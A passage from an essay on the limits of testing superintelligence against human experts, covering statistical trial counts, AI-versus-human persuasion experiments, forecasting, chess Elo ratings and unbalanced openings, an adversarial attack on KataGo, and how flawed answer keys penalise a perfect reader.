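The bound holds only for programs that compare items in pairs. If the items are whole numbers, a program can sort them digit by digit without comparing them. A more intelligent agent may gain more by noticing another method that the rules allow than by improving the usual one, and an examiner who fixes the method in advance will rule out that gain.

Some mature technologies are also near a physical limit. Large electrical transformers already deliver more than 99 percent of the power they receive, so a better designer could save less than 1 percent of that power. The designer could still make transformers cheaper, lighter or quicker to build, and those measures may have much more headroom.

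Competition between traders removes most of the price movements they can predict, so the market is hard to beat. If traders could foresee that a share selling for $100 today would sell for $110 next week, they would buy it now, and the price would rise at once. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports Kahneman and Klein's view that there are practically no valid cues from which experts could learn to predict the future value of individual shares by intuition. This is good evidence that a typical expert will not beat the market by intuition, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because there may be patterns that no trader has found.

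In all of these cases, the human side of the comparison includes the work of many people. An ordinary programmer who sorts a list with merge sort uses von Neumann's work, and a trader who accepts the market price uses the judgment of everyone who has traded the share. A superintelligence that only matches the programmer or the trader has therefore matched a civilisation's accumulated work. That may be a reasonable standard, since Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with large organisations rather than individuals, but it hides differences between individual agents. If neither the programmer nor the machine had ever seen a sorting method, the programmer might take weeks to invent a good one, while the machine might take a few seconds.

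An examiner could try to show that difference by withholding the literature from both of them. This would work for a person who had not studied the subject, but not for a system that had read most of the literature during training.

Long effort also doesn't prove that a result is near its limit. Computer scientists have studied how to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) for decades because much software depends on it, yet Genewein and colleagues list faster matrix-multiplication algorithms among recent discoveries by AI systems. Without a proven bound, we can't tell whether a record that has stood for fifty years is close to the limit or only the best that people have thought of.

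### What a small lead costs in trials

When there is some headroom but not much, an examiner can in principle detect a better agent by running more trials. If two agents succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the trials are independent, the number that each agent needs is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 comes from requiring an 80 percent chance of detection at the 5 percent level, as in the forecasting example. This requires an expected lead of 2.8 standard errors. An expected lead of 2 standard errors, the threshold in the tests described earlier, would give about an even chance of detection.

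| Success rate of the weaker agent | Success rate of the stronger agent | Trials for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 17 |
| 90% | 99% | about 97 |
| 97% | 99% | about 765 |
| 99% | 99.9% | about 1,060 |
| 99.9% | 100% | about 7,840 |

To show that a flawless agent is better than a very good human, an examiner needs enough trials for the human to fail about eight times. If the best doctor makes a certain mistake once in a thousand cases, the comparison takes about 8,000 cases. The same rule works for draughts if we ignore drawn games. Tinsley lost 2 of his 39 games against Chinook in 1992. A perfect program that beat him at that rate would need about 156 games to show that it was better, four times the length of that match.

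The examiner can reduce the number of tasks by giving both agents the same ones. In the best case, the 99 percent agent fails only on tasks that the 97 percent agent also fails, and about 400 shared tasks are enough. But if the agents' failures are unrelated, sharing tasks does not reduce the number needed.

Whether 765 trials is a lot depends on the task. A computer can mark 765 arithmetic problems in a moment. A surgeon who performs an operation 150 times a year would need about five years to complete the human's 765 trials, and the patients, the equipment and the surgeon's own skill would change in the meantime.

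Small leads can become large ones when a task has many steps. Suppose a project has 100 independent steps and one failure ruins it. An agent that succeeds at 97 percent of steps completes about 5 percent of such projects, and an agent that succeeds at 99 percent completes about 37 percent. People can therefore be near the limit on every step of a project and far from the limit on the whole. An examiner needs only about 22 projects from each agent to tell the two apart, but those contain 2,200 steps, and marking steps separately would require only 765. In practice, people and machines check their work and repair mistakes, which makes the gap smaller if the weaker agent is good at repairs and larger if it isn't. An examiner who looks only at short tasks may conclude that people are close to the optimum in a field where most long projects fail.

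## Are most real problems already solved about as well as they can be?

People can get very close to the best attainable result, as draughts and sorting show. Premise 3 is the much broader claim that this is usual on the tasks people can set and mark. Nobody has listed those tasks and measured how much room for improvement each one has, so the dispute rests on general arguments and a few cases. The most useful cases are forecasting and persuasion, because two people who expect AI to have little room to improve on human experts chose them as examples in advance.

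### Why human experts might be near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, think human limitations leave AI a lot of room to outperform people on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. One is chess, where they attribute the machines' advantage to speed in a passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026. On many other tasks, they argue, much of the error is irreducible because it comes from chance in the events themselves, and people already perform close to the limit this sets.

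"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A later guide on the website of the same name adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

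The economist Noah Smith suggests why the limit might be close in an essay that Asia Times republished. If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, it can never extract more than the data contain. Smith thinks people may already be nearly as good as possible at finding patterns in sparse data and using them to make judgments. He expects that the mathematician Terence Tao, though extraordinary at mathematics, would sound like any fairly smart man when talking about where to have lunch. AI may become much better than Tao at mathematics without ever becoming much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant.

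Smith is right that the data limit how well anyone can do. Suppose two illnesses are equally common, and a certain finding points to the right one 80 percent of the time. A doctor who follows the finding is right in 80 percent of cases, and a superintelligence with no other information can do no better. If the patient's file contains three such findings, and they are independent among patients with the same illness, the best rule is to follow the majority, which is right in about 90 percent of cases, or about 94 percent with five findings.

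A doctor who uses one finding when the file contains five is therefore 14 points below the limit. Smith's argument shows that there is a limit, but not whether people are using one finding or all five. Smith also takes the data as given, and quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who says that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but produces no new facts. That is true of an agent that can only read the file, but one that can order another test may get more information than the doctor did, and choosing the right test takes intelligence.

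Smith presents all this as a possibility and also offers one of the better objections to it. He suggests there may be "cloud laws", regularities that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but that AI could still use. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws behind human language and made little progress, yet language models now produce it reliably. If elections or economies contain such regularities, AI could reduce some of the error that seems irreducible to us.

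A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, gave a different reason to expect little room for improvement. People who notice that someone is working against their goals think about it and change their behaviour, which makes them harder to predict or persuade. The reader compared this to the halting problem, the proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. People do react this way, but the proof only rules out a method that never fails. It doesn't establish how often the best forecaster would fail, or whether people already fail as rarely as possible.

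Others argue from chess that the best people are closer to perfection than to the ordinary person. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, gives a peak rating of about 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, and 3,358 for Komodo, probably the strongest program in 2016. Carlsen was 476 points below the program and some 2,080 above a beginner rated 800. But Komodo did not play perfectly, so the distance from Carlsen to perfect play is larger by an unknown amount. Even the 476-point gap is large, since the rating formula gives Carlsen an expected score of only about 6 percent against Komodo.

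### Tasks chosen because people can do them

If an undergraduate and Terence Tao both get full marks on a quiz from a children's counting book, it would be absurd to conclude that mathematical ability stops mattering at undergraduate level. Critics say that believing most problems are nearly solved is the same mistake on a larger scale. Most of what we call problems are things people can do or nearly do, because people wrote the textbooks, exams and job descriptions, so we should expect the best people to do well on them.

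A chimpanzee who set an intelligence test might include tasks such as remembering where the fruit is. A person would do a little better than a good chimpanzee, and the examiner might conclude that chimpanzees were near the limit. The chimpanzee would not ask whether there are infinitely many prime numbers, and could not mark the answer. Gwern makes a related point by comparing neuron counts. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem to be as good at catching mice as that might suggest. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and can do things cats cannot, such as travel to the moon.

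This objection explains why Premise 3, which concerns only tasks that people can set and mark, might be true. It refutes only the stronger conclusion that a superintelligence would have little to add, because that conclusion extends the result to problems nobody has thought of setting.

Narayanan and Kapoor can also point out that nobody chose election forecasting because people are good at it. People have long wanted to predict the future, and they are still bad at it. If the best forecasters are near the limit at this task, the reason must be chance or missing data rather than a biased choice of tasks.

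Some defenders go further and argue that, with enough time, paper and computers, a person could work through any reasoning that a machine could. Gwern answers this kind of argument by pointing out that people do not have unlimited time. An ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant has existed. This matters for testing because every test has a time limit, and a person who needed ten thousand years to prove a theorem would fail.

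Whether "most" problems are near the limit also depends on how we list them. A list based on a hospital's job descriptions would include measuring blood pressure and writing discharge letters, which the staff already do about as well as anyone could. A list of the hospital's aims would include keeping people with pancreatic cancer alive, and few doctors would claim that current survival rates are close to the best possible. Nobody knows how to achieve aims like this well, but success is easy to measure by counting the patients who are alive after five years.

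So Premise 3 depends partly on examiners' habit of testing tasks rather than aims. Examiners can test aims instead, but aims like this one take years to grade, and achieving them depends on much besides the agent's decisions.

### Hard problems with good approximate answers

Another argument that there is little room for improvement comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For many problems, including the travelling-salesman problem, the time needed by every known method of finding the exact answer can grow exponentially. If each extra city doubled the work, a machine with a thousand times the computing power could handle only about ten more cities in the same time. The writer Ramez Naam has argued that many real problems are like this, so even large increases in intelligence would bring small gains.

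Gwern replies that the theorems mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. An agent can accept a small chance of error, or use the fact that real cases are easier than the worst ones. It can also change the problem. A robot that navigates a warehouse badly will do much better if someone paints lines on the floor.

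Protein folding was one of Naam's examples, because some versions of it are exponentially hard. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, human progress on predicting protein structures stopped at about 40 percent accuracy, and AlphaFold then reached about 90 percent. AlphaFold only had to predict well for the proteins that biologists care about, which doesn't require a quick exact solution to every version of the problem. The essay adds that AlphaFold's gain didn't come from speed, the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give for machines' lead in chess.

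This is the clearest case in which a long human plateau turned out to be far below the limit. Someone who had estimated the room for improvement in 2015 from the specialists' slow progress would have put it much too low. Such cases show that experts can be far from the limit without knowing it, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. We hear when AI breaks a plateau, but rarely when a new system fails to improve on an existing method such as merge sort.

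The route through 1.9 million cities also gives some support to Premise 3. A superintelligence could shorten that route by at most about 0.05 percent, because specialists and their software have already brought it that close to the shortest possible. People who draw routes by eye produce ones about 11 percent longer than the shortest, even on problems with only about a hundred points. People are therefore near the limit at planning routes only if we let them use software.

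Narayanan and Kapoor would let people use AI in the comparison. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true more or less by definition, since any improvement in the AI also improves the team. That is a good objection to using the comparison as a test, because people who can always use the system being tested will never lose to it by much, however able it is. Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions avoid this problem by allowing people only simple automated tools, so an experiment can show the predictions to be wrong.

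### Small leads with large effects

Even if people are near the limit, the remaining gap may be worth a lot. Gwern gives the example of a shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 percent of inefficiency from its planning. Suppose the company spends 60 percent of its revenue on transport and keeps 3 percent as profit. If better planning cuts transport costs by 2 percent, the company saves 1.2 percent of its revenue, and its profit rises by 40 percent.

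Small advantages also accumulate. After 40 years, an investor who beats the market by one percentage point every year will have nearly 50 percent more than one who matches it. Gwern makes the same point with the chess ratings of Carlsen and Komodo. If Komodo won 94 percent of games and there were no draws, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

None of this contradicts Premise 3. The shipping company's old plans were within about 2 percent of the best possible, which fits the premise. The examples instead challenge the inference that a superintelligence would make little difference because people are already near the limit. The argument about tests does not need that inference. The examples show that a superintelligence could get unremarkable scores on a set of controlled tests and still be much more successful than people at real work.

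Whether a solution is "near the limit" also depends on the unit we choose. The same improvement is 2 percent of the transport cost and 40 percent of the profit. An examiner who compares two companies by profit instead of route length will see a larger difference, but some of that benefit is offset by a larger error, because profit also depends on fuel prices, strikes and the weather.

### What happened with persuasion

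*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Participants were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked with an AI system about something neutral, and the persuasive effect is the shift in agreement compared with that group.

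The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four former world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

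| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the participant, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose by about one point, which may have been chance. The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. Measured the same way, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

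No individual did better than the AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader, and the highest, for one of the coached debaters, was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. They adjusted each estimate towards the average for that person's group, which is sensible when each person has had only a couple of dozen conversations but tends to hide an exceptional persuader. Without the adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

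So expert persuaders were not near the limit on this task. The controlled test showed this clearly, since the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was about six times its standard error. The test could detect this lead because it needed no answer key. It measured participants' stated opinions, which a better persuader could keep moving beyond the point any human had reached. Participants who already agreed with the statement had less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may partly explain why the AI's lead was 3.7 points among people whose first rating was fairly high, compared with 8.7 among those whose first rating was fairly low.

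The reason for the AI's lead is more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that wrote about as much as the debaters and took as long. Its effect differed from the coached debaters' by 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the effect closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

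On this evidence, the AI won because it could say more, and speed is the human limitation that Narayanan and Kapoor single out. It is unclear whether a controlled test should hold writing time equal or count fast writing as part of the skill. The fair comparison under equal writing time is with the restricted AI, which showed no headroom above the coached debaters, whereas counting speed as skill gives a headroom of at least 4 points. The tie also applies only to the systems in the experiment, because a more able system might find 51 words that work better than any the debaters or the present AI thought of.

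The prediction about self-interest is still open. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. Giving cost participants real money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a similar test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity voluntarily. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says their prediction is already failing and mentions suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. These cases are evidence that chatbots can be dangerous, but they do not show that AI is better than people at this kind of persuasion, because they include no comparison with a human persuader.

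The AI's lead was also much smaller when measured by lasting changes of mind than by answers given straight after the conversation. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

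### What happened with forecasting

There is less evidence on forecasting, and it does not yet contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute showing that language models had already overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20 percent behind superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The essay puts that gap at about one year of progress, and the institute's straight-line projection had the models catching up by mid-2027.

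By overtaking the median member of the public, the models confirmed what superforecasters had already shown, that ordinary people are not near the limit. The prediction was about trained people, who were still ahead on these figures. Even if the models match them on schedule, this will not refute Premise 3, because the premise leads us to expect that a superintelligence would tie with the best people.

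We can't tell from the superforecasters' scores how much better a forecaster could do, because their remaining error may be pure chance or may come from evidence they missed. We could be sure that better forecasting was possible only if another forecaster beat them. If AI systems keep improving at other tasks but their forecasting scores level off near those of the superforecasters, Premise 3 will look much more plausible for forecasting, but not certain, because a system that learns mainly from human forecasts and market prices might stop near the human level for that reason alone. If the scores keep improving at the same rate, Premise 3 is wrong for forecasting, and the AI's lead over the superforecasters will be a minimum estimate of how much they could have improved.

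### Where the premise holds

Premise 3 is well supported for small, bounded tasks, where people can reach the optimum or come within a few percent of it, and for problems such as sorting and planning long routes, where many people have worked for decades and a proof shows how little room for improvement remains. It is plausible for noisy outcomes when the agent has the same poor data as everyone else, though forecasting shows how hard it is to tell real chance from ignorance. These three kinds of task make up much of what people do every day, and the first kind makes up most of what they put in exams.

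The premise that most real problems are already solved about as well as they can be fails for tasks where an agent does better by handling more information than a person can in the time available. These tasks now include short text conversations about politics. The premise also failed for predicting protein structure, where the number of possibilities was enormous and specialists' slow progress made the limit seem closer than it was. It is doubtful for long projects, where small errors add up, and for goals that people have never come close to achieving.

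Premise 3 is therefore unproven and probably false for most real problems. It is probably true for the short tasks with known answers that fill most existing tests, and the rest of the argument holds for tests made of those tasks. Measuring a superintelligence requires other tasks. The persuasion experiments show that suitable ones exist, but in those experiments the people being persuaded could report the result themselves, so nobody had to judge whether the AI's arguments were good. Many tasks don't have this advantage.

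## Games, where players rank one another

Chess programs have been far better than people for years, and their developers can still measure small improvements in them. The rules of chess determine who has won, so, as in the persuasion experiments, nobody has to judge the quality of what an agent produces.

Manheim shows why this matters with a thought experiment set in 1970. The best chess programs of the day, such as Mac Hack VI, won some tournaments but couldn't compete with grandmasters. Suppose we had measured their progress by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The grades would have matched the programs' strength for decades, but no longer did by the late 1990s, because grandmasters don't always choose the winning move. A decade later, every chess program was better than the best people, and a low grade would often have meant only that the grandmaster had misunderstood the move.

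A grandmaster cannot learn much about a chess engine's strength by playing it, because he would lose to an engine slightly better than him and to one vastly better. Engines therefore play one another. Manheim says these games are how we know that engines did not become wildly better than the best grandmasters until about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

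### How wins become ratings

Chess players use Elo ratings to turn results into numbers. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.909, or ten points for every one the opponent gets. Another 400 points makes the ratio a hundred to one. The curve is the one that item response theory uses for exam questions, with an opponent in place of the question and about 174 Elo points to one unit of ability.

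A human opponent, like an easy test question, does little to distinguish very strong players. An engine rated 800 Elo points above a human has an expected score of 0.990 per game, and an engine rated 1,200 points above the human has an expected score of 0.999. Over a hundred games against the human, their expected totals differ by less than one point, so an examiner would need more than a thousand games from each engine to tell them apart with any confidence. If the engines play each other, the stronger one has an expected score of 0.909 per game, and a dozen games will usually show which is better if there are no draws.

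Testers use a ladder of opponents to rate engines far above people. Suppose an engine scores 76 percent against the human champion, which is a lead of 200 rating points. A second engine scores 76 percent against the first, and each later engine does the same against the one before it. The sixth engine is then 1,200 points above the champion, although it has never played a human. Testers need only opponents of similar strength, and each new engine can serve as an opponent for the next. By contrast, psychologists who gave a gifted 12-year-old an exam for 17-year-olds needed a group more able than the child.

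Each step of the ladder adds some error. If the standard error of one step is 10 points and the errors are independent, the standard error over six steps is about 24 points. Playing more games reduces this error but does not correct a mistake in the formula itself. The formula assumes that a single number describes each player's strength. Under that assumption, if A scores 64 percent against B, and B scores 64 percent against C, then A must score 76 percent against C, but real players' results may differ.

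In the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, is rated 348 to 521 points higher than Stockfish 8, released in November 2016. The gap depends on how much time the engines had. By the rating formula, the new version would take between 88 and 95 percent of the points in games against the old one. People lose to both versions, so matches against people could not have measured this progress.

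Engines can also play enough games for testers to detect tiny leads. *Next Chess Move's Dev Builds » 20260101-1453 (2026)* records one small change to Stockfish that the developers accepted after 115,520 quick games and 63,672 longer ones. In the quick games, the new version won 30,164 and lost 29,735, a lead of about 1.3 Elo points. A surgeon who performs 150 operations a year would need about 770 years to match the number of quick games.

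### Draws, and openings that prevent them

A better player would have much less room to outscore the strongest engines in games that start from the normal position. Most experts believe that chess, like draughts, is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved this for chess. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, nearly 100 percent of games between top engines of similar strength are draws if they start from the normal position or a balanced opening, especially when the engines have plenty of time.

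*Next Chess Move's Dev Builds » 20260901-1504 (2026)* gives a more recent figure, from a statistical model that Stockfish's developers fitted in September 2026 to about two million games the engine played against versions of itself. The model predicts a draw 98.7 percent of the time from a level position with roughly three-quarters of the material still on the board. The games used unbalanced openings, so the observed rate from the normal starting position could differ.

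Draws limit how far apart two ratings can be. An engine that always drew with White and always lost with Black would score 25 percent even against a perfect player. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating gap of only 191 points. If the engine also always drew with Black, a match could not distinguish it from the perfect player.

In the FAQ's example match between two engines, one wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. Equal players would split the decisive games at least this unevenly only about once in 4,500 matches, so the first engine is almost certainly better. But its lead is only about 60 Elo points, compared with 391 if the draws are left out.

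The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) does not start its games from the normal position, partly because it expects that close to 90 percent of games between strong, closely matched engines would then be draws. If 95 games of a 100-game final were drawn, the champion might have three wins to the opponent's two, and luck could have decided the title. TCEC also wants to entertain its audience and see engines play a wide variety of positions. In one of its tests, 88 of 100 games between leading engines fell into only five categories of opening.

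The organisers instead choose openings that give one side an advantage, and the engines play each opening twice, once from each side. A better engine may win with the favoured side and hold a draw with the other. The most useful openings are close to the boundary between a win and a draw, for the same reason that an exam question is most informative when the candidate has an even chance of answering it correctly.

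*Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, by the engine tester Stefan Pohl, reports the results of 1,000 games between Stockfish 16 and Torch 1 from each of several sets of openings. The table gives White's advantage in pawns, as evaluated by another engine. The last column is Stockfish's lead divided by its standard error, which is calculated as if all the games were independent.

| White's advantage in the openings | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Lead in Elo points | Lead in standard errors |
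|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 64, 916, 20 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 0.85 to 0.94 | 335, 569, 96 | 85 | 12.4 |
| 0.95 to 1.04 | 415, 426, 159 | 92 | 11.4 |
| 1.05 to 1.14 | 430, 329, 241 | 67 | 7.5 |

A tester using openings in the second row could reach the same certainty as with the balanced set in about a sixth of the games. A larger advantage eventually makes the test worse, because each engine wins its game with the favoured side and the two results cancel out. Pohl advises testers to choose a smaller advantage if fewer than 45 percent of their games are draws.

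TCEC's finals have become much more decisive as the openings have changed. In the final that ended in February 2019, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by ten wins to nine, with 81 draws, which is close to the result that TCEC's organisers say luck could decide. *Opening selection for the TCEC 14 superfinal* (Vassilis, 2019) quotes Jeroen Noomen, who chose the openings, as saying that one side typically had a slight advantage. For the 2025 final, he chose positions on the edge between a win and a draw, according to *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (Chessdom, 2025). In the latest final, which ended the January to April 2026 season, Stockfish beat Reckless by 41 wins to 23, with only 36 draws, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish faced different opponents in 2019 and 2026, so the openings may not explain the whole change,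 but the fall in draws does not show that the engines have become worse at holding level positions.

Testers disagree about whether unbalanced openings still measure ability at chess. In *ShashChess*, a 2024 forum discussion that includes Pohl, another member objected that these openings create a different type of game, and that the engine that is better at it might not be better at normal chess. Pohl's results are some evidence against this, since Stockfish finished ahead with all 18 sets of openings he reports, but they involve only one pair of engines. The objection is stronger for the size of a lead. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over Stockfish 17 in the project's own tests, but only 10 to 31 on the Computer Chess Index, which uses a balanced set of openings. Hardware and time limits may also account for some of this difference.

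### Ratings have no fixed zero

Elo ratings measure only the differences in strength between players. If we added 1,000 points to every rating on a list, the predicted results would not change. Stockfish 15.1 had more than 4,000 points on some lists, according to the project's FAQ, but between 3,488 and 3,611 on the Computer Chess Index.

Engine ratings therefore can't be read as if they were human ratings. The Computer Chess Index runs some engines on Lichess, a website where people also play, to study how the two scales relate, and warns that they are not directly comparable. The Stockfish project considers it almost impossible to rate its engine on a human scale, because a person would have to play it until he had at least a few draws and wins. Someone rated 1,200 points lower would need about 5,000 games to score five points.

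A rating also doesn't measure how close a player is to perfection. For some games, exploitability is a better measure. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines it as how much an opponent who plays the best reply to a player's strategy gains above the value of the game under perfect play. A player with an exploitability of zero can't be beaten on average by any opponent.

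A simple two-player poker game shows how this works. There is $10 in the pot, and Anna holds either a winning or a losing card, with equal probability. Only she knows which. She may bet $10. If she does, Ben must either add $10 to call or give up the pot. If she doesn't, whoever has the better card takes the pot.

Anna's unbeatable strategy is to bet with every winning card and with half of the losing ones. If Ben always gives up, she wins $10 in three-quarters of the hands. If he always calls, she wins $20 in half of the hands and loses $10 in a quarter. Either way she averages $7.50 per hand, and no mixture of calling and giving up can reduce it.

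If Anna never bluffs, Ben's best reply is to give up whenever she bets. Her average then falls to $5, so her exploitability is $2.50 per hand. But if Ben calls every bet, she makes $10 per hand by never bluffing, more than she would make with the unbeatable strategy. A ranking based on matches against people who call too often would put her above a player nobody can beat.

Wang and colleagues note that researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only for some small games. For some kinds of poker, researchers have used search to find a lower bound. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for an exact calculation, but researchers can train an opponent to beat one particular player. The opponent's results against that player give a lower bound on the player's exploitability.

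### The weakness in KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to play against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and its makers' rating tests gave no reason to doubt that it was far better than any human. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's neural network to predict the replies. This took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

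Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect from capture. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human at this setting. The adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

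The adversary is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at some superhuman settings, which would put it more than 600 points above KataGo. The Elo formula would then predict that it beats an amateur almost every time.

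KataGo was far better than people at ordinary games of Go, but its rating did not show that it was nearly as exploitable as a program can be. If two players take each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees half the points, so no player's exploitability can be more than half a point per game. An adversary that wins 97 percent of its games against KataGo shows that KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 points per game.

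Human experts have also learned the adversary's method and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. The weakness has proved hard to remove. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust? (2024)* reports that versions of KataGo trained against such attacks still lost to new ones, as did a professional-level Go program with a different kind of neural network. According to the paper, self-play may be the cause, because a program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so little in its training corrects them.

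Ratings have the same problem if most of the engines on a list have learned in similar ways. A high rating is good evidence of how an agent will do against opponents like those it has met, but much weaker evidence of how it will do against an opponent who is looking for its mistakes. Testers can look for those mistakes directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds (2025)* describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a given program fails and does not require training an adversary.

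### Why most work has no such contest

In chess, the rules determine the winner, the players can swap sides and play again, and a game costs almost nothing. These conditions rarely occur together. A judge decides who wins a lawsuit, and one side may have had the better case from the start. Traders compete for money, which is easy to count, but nobody can rerun the same week in the market with their positions swapped. Two doctors can recommend different treatments, but the patient can receive only one.

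The Elo formula can be applied to almost any task if people vote on which of two answers is better, and some chatbot rankings work this way. But votes measure which answer people prefer, so the difficulty with the grandmasters in Manheim's example applies here too. If voters can't recognise the better answer, a more able system doesn't get a higher rating for giving it. More votes would make the ratings more precise but wouldn't correct this.

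Contests also test a narrower range of abilities than superintelligence requires. Researchers have proposed contests in which language models set questions for one another and criticise the answers. These would cover more subjects, but someone would still have to settle disputes over the answers.

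## When no one can mark the answer

Outside games, an examiner usually has to check an agent's answer against a key that people wrote. Premise 5 depends partly on what happens when the agent knows more than those people, as in Manheim's example of the cancer that no doctor can see.

### How a perfect reader loses marks

Suppose a panel of radiologists writes the answer key for a test of 1,000 scans and gets 950 of them right. A perfect reader disagrees with the key on the other 50 and scores 95 percent. Another system, trained on the same radiologists' readings, repeats all 50 of their mistakes and makes 50 more of its own. Only the new mistakes count against it, so it also scores 95 percent, although it misreads 100 scans.

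If each scan has only two possible readings, the score is

score = 1 − e − k + 2s,

where e is the reader's error rate, k is the key's error rate, and s is the share of scans that both get wrong.

| Reader | Mistakes in 1,000 scans | Mistakes shared with the key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Makes 50 mistakes, none of them in the key | 50 | 0 | 90% |
| Repeats the key's mistakes and adds 50 | 100 | 50 | 95% |
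| Exact copy of the key | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Correcting a mistake raises a reader's score, unless the key contains the same mistake, in which case it lowers the score. Suppose a developer improves the system that makes 100 mistakes, starting with the 50 that are its own. Its score rises from 95 to 100 percent, then falls back to 95 percent as it stops repeating the radiologists' mistakes. A developer who kept the highest-scoring version would have a system that matches the radiologists exactly, including their mistakes.

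The errors in the key do little harm while systems are much worse than the radiologists. If one system makes 300 mistakes and another makes 200, and the key shares none of these mistakes, they score 65 and 75 percent, so the better system still scores higher. This is why keys written by experts have worked well. They become misleading only when a system makes about as few mistakes as the experts do.

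An examiner could correct the key by checking later which patients fell ill, though Manheim doubts that anyone will. The examiner would have to follow up only the 50 patients on whom the perfect reader and the key disagree.

Advice about treatment is harder to check than a diagnosis, because a tumour grows even if the answer key is wrong, while a treatment has a result only if somebody gives it. If a system recommends a medicine that doctors believe is harmful, they will reject it, and nobody will find out whether the advice was good. A randomised trial could settle the question, but doctors would have to agree to test a treatment they expect to hurt their patients.

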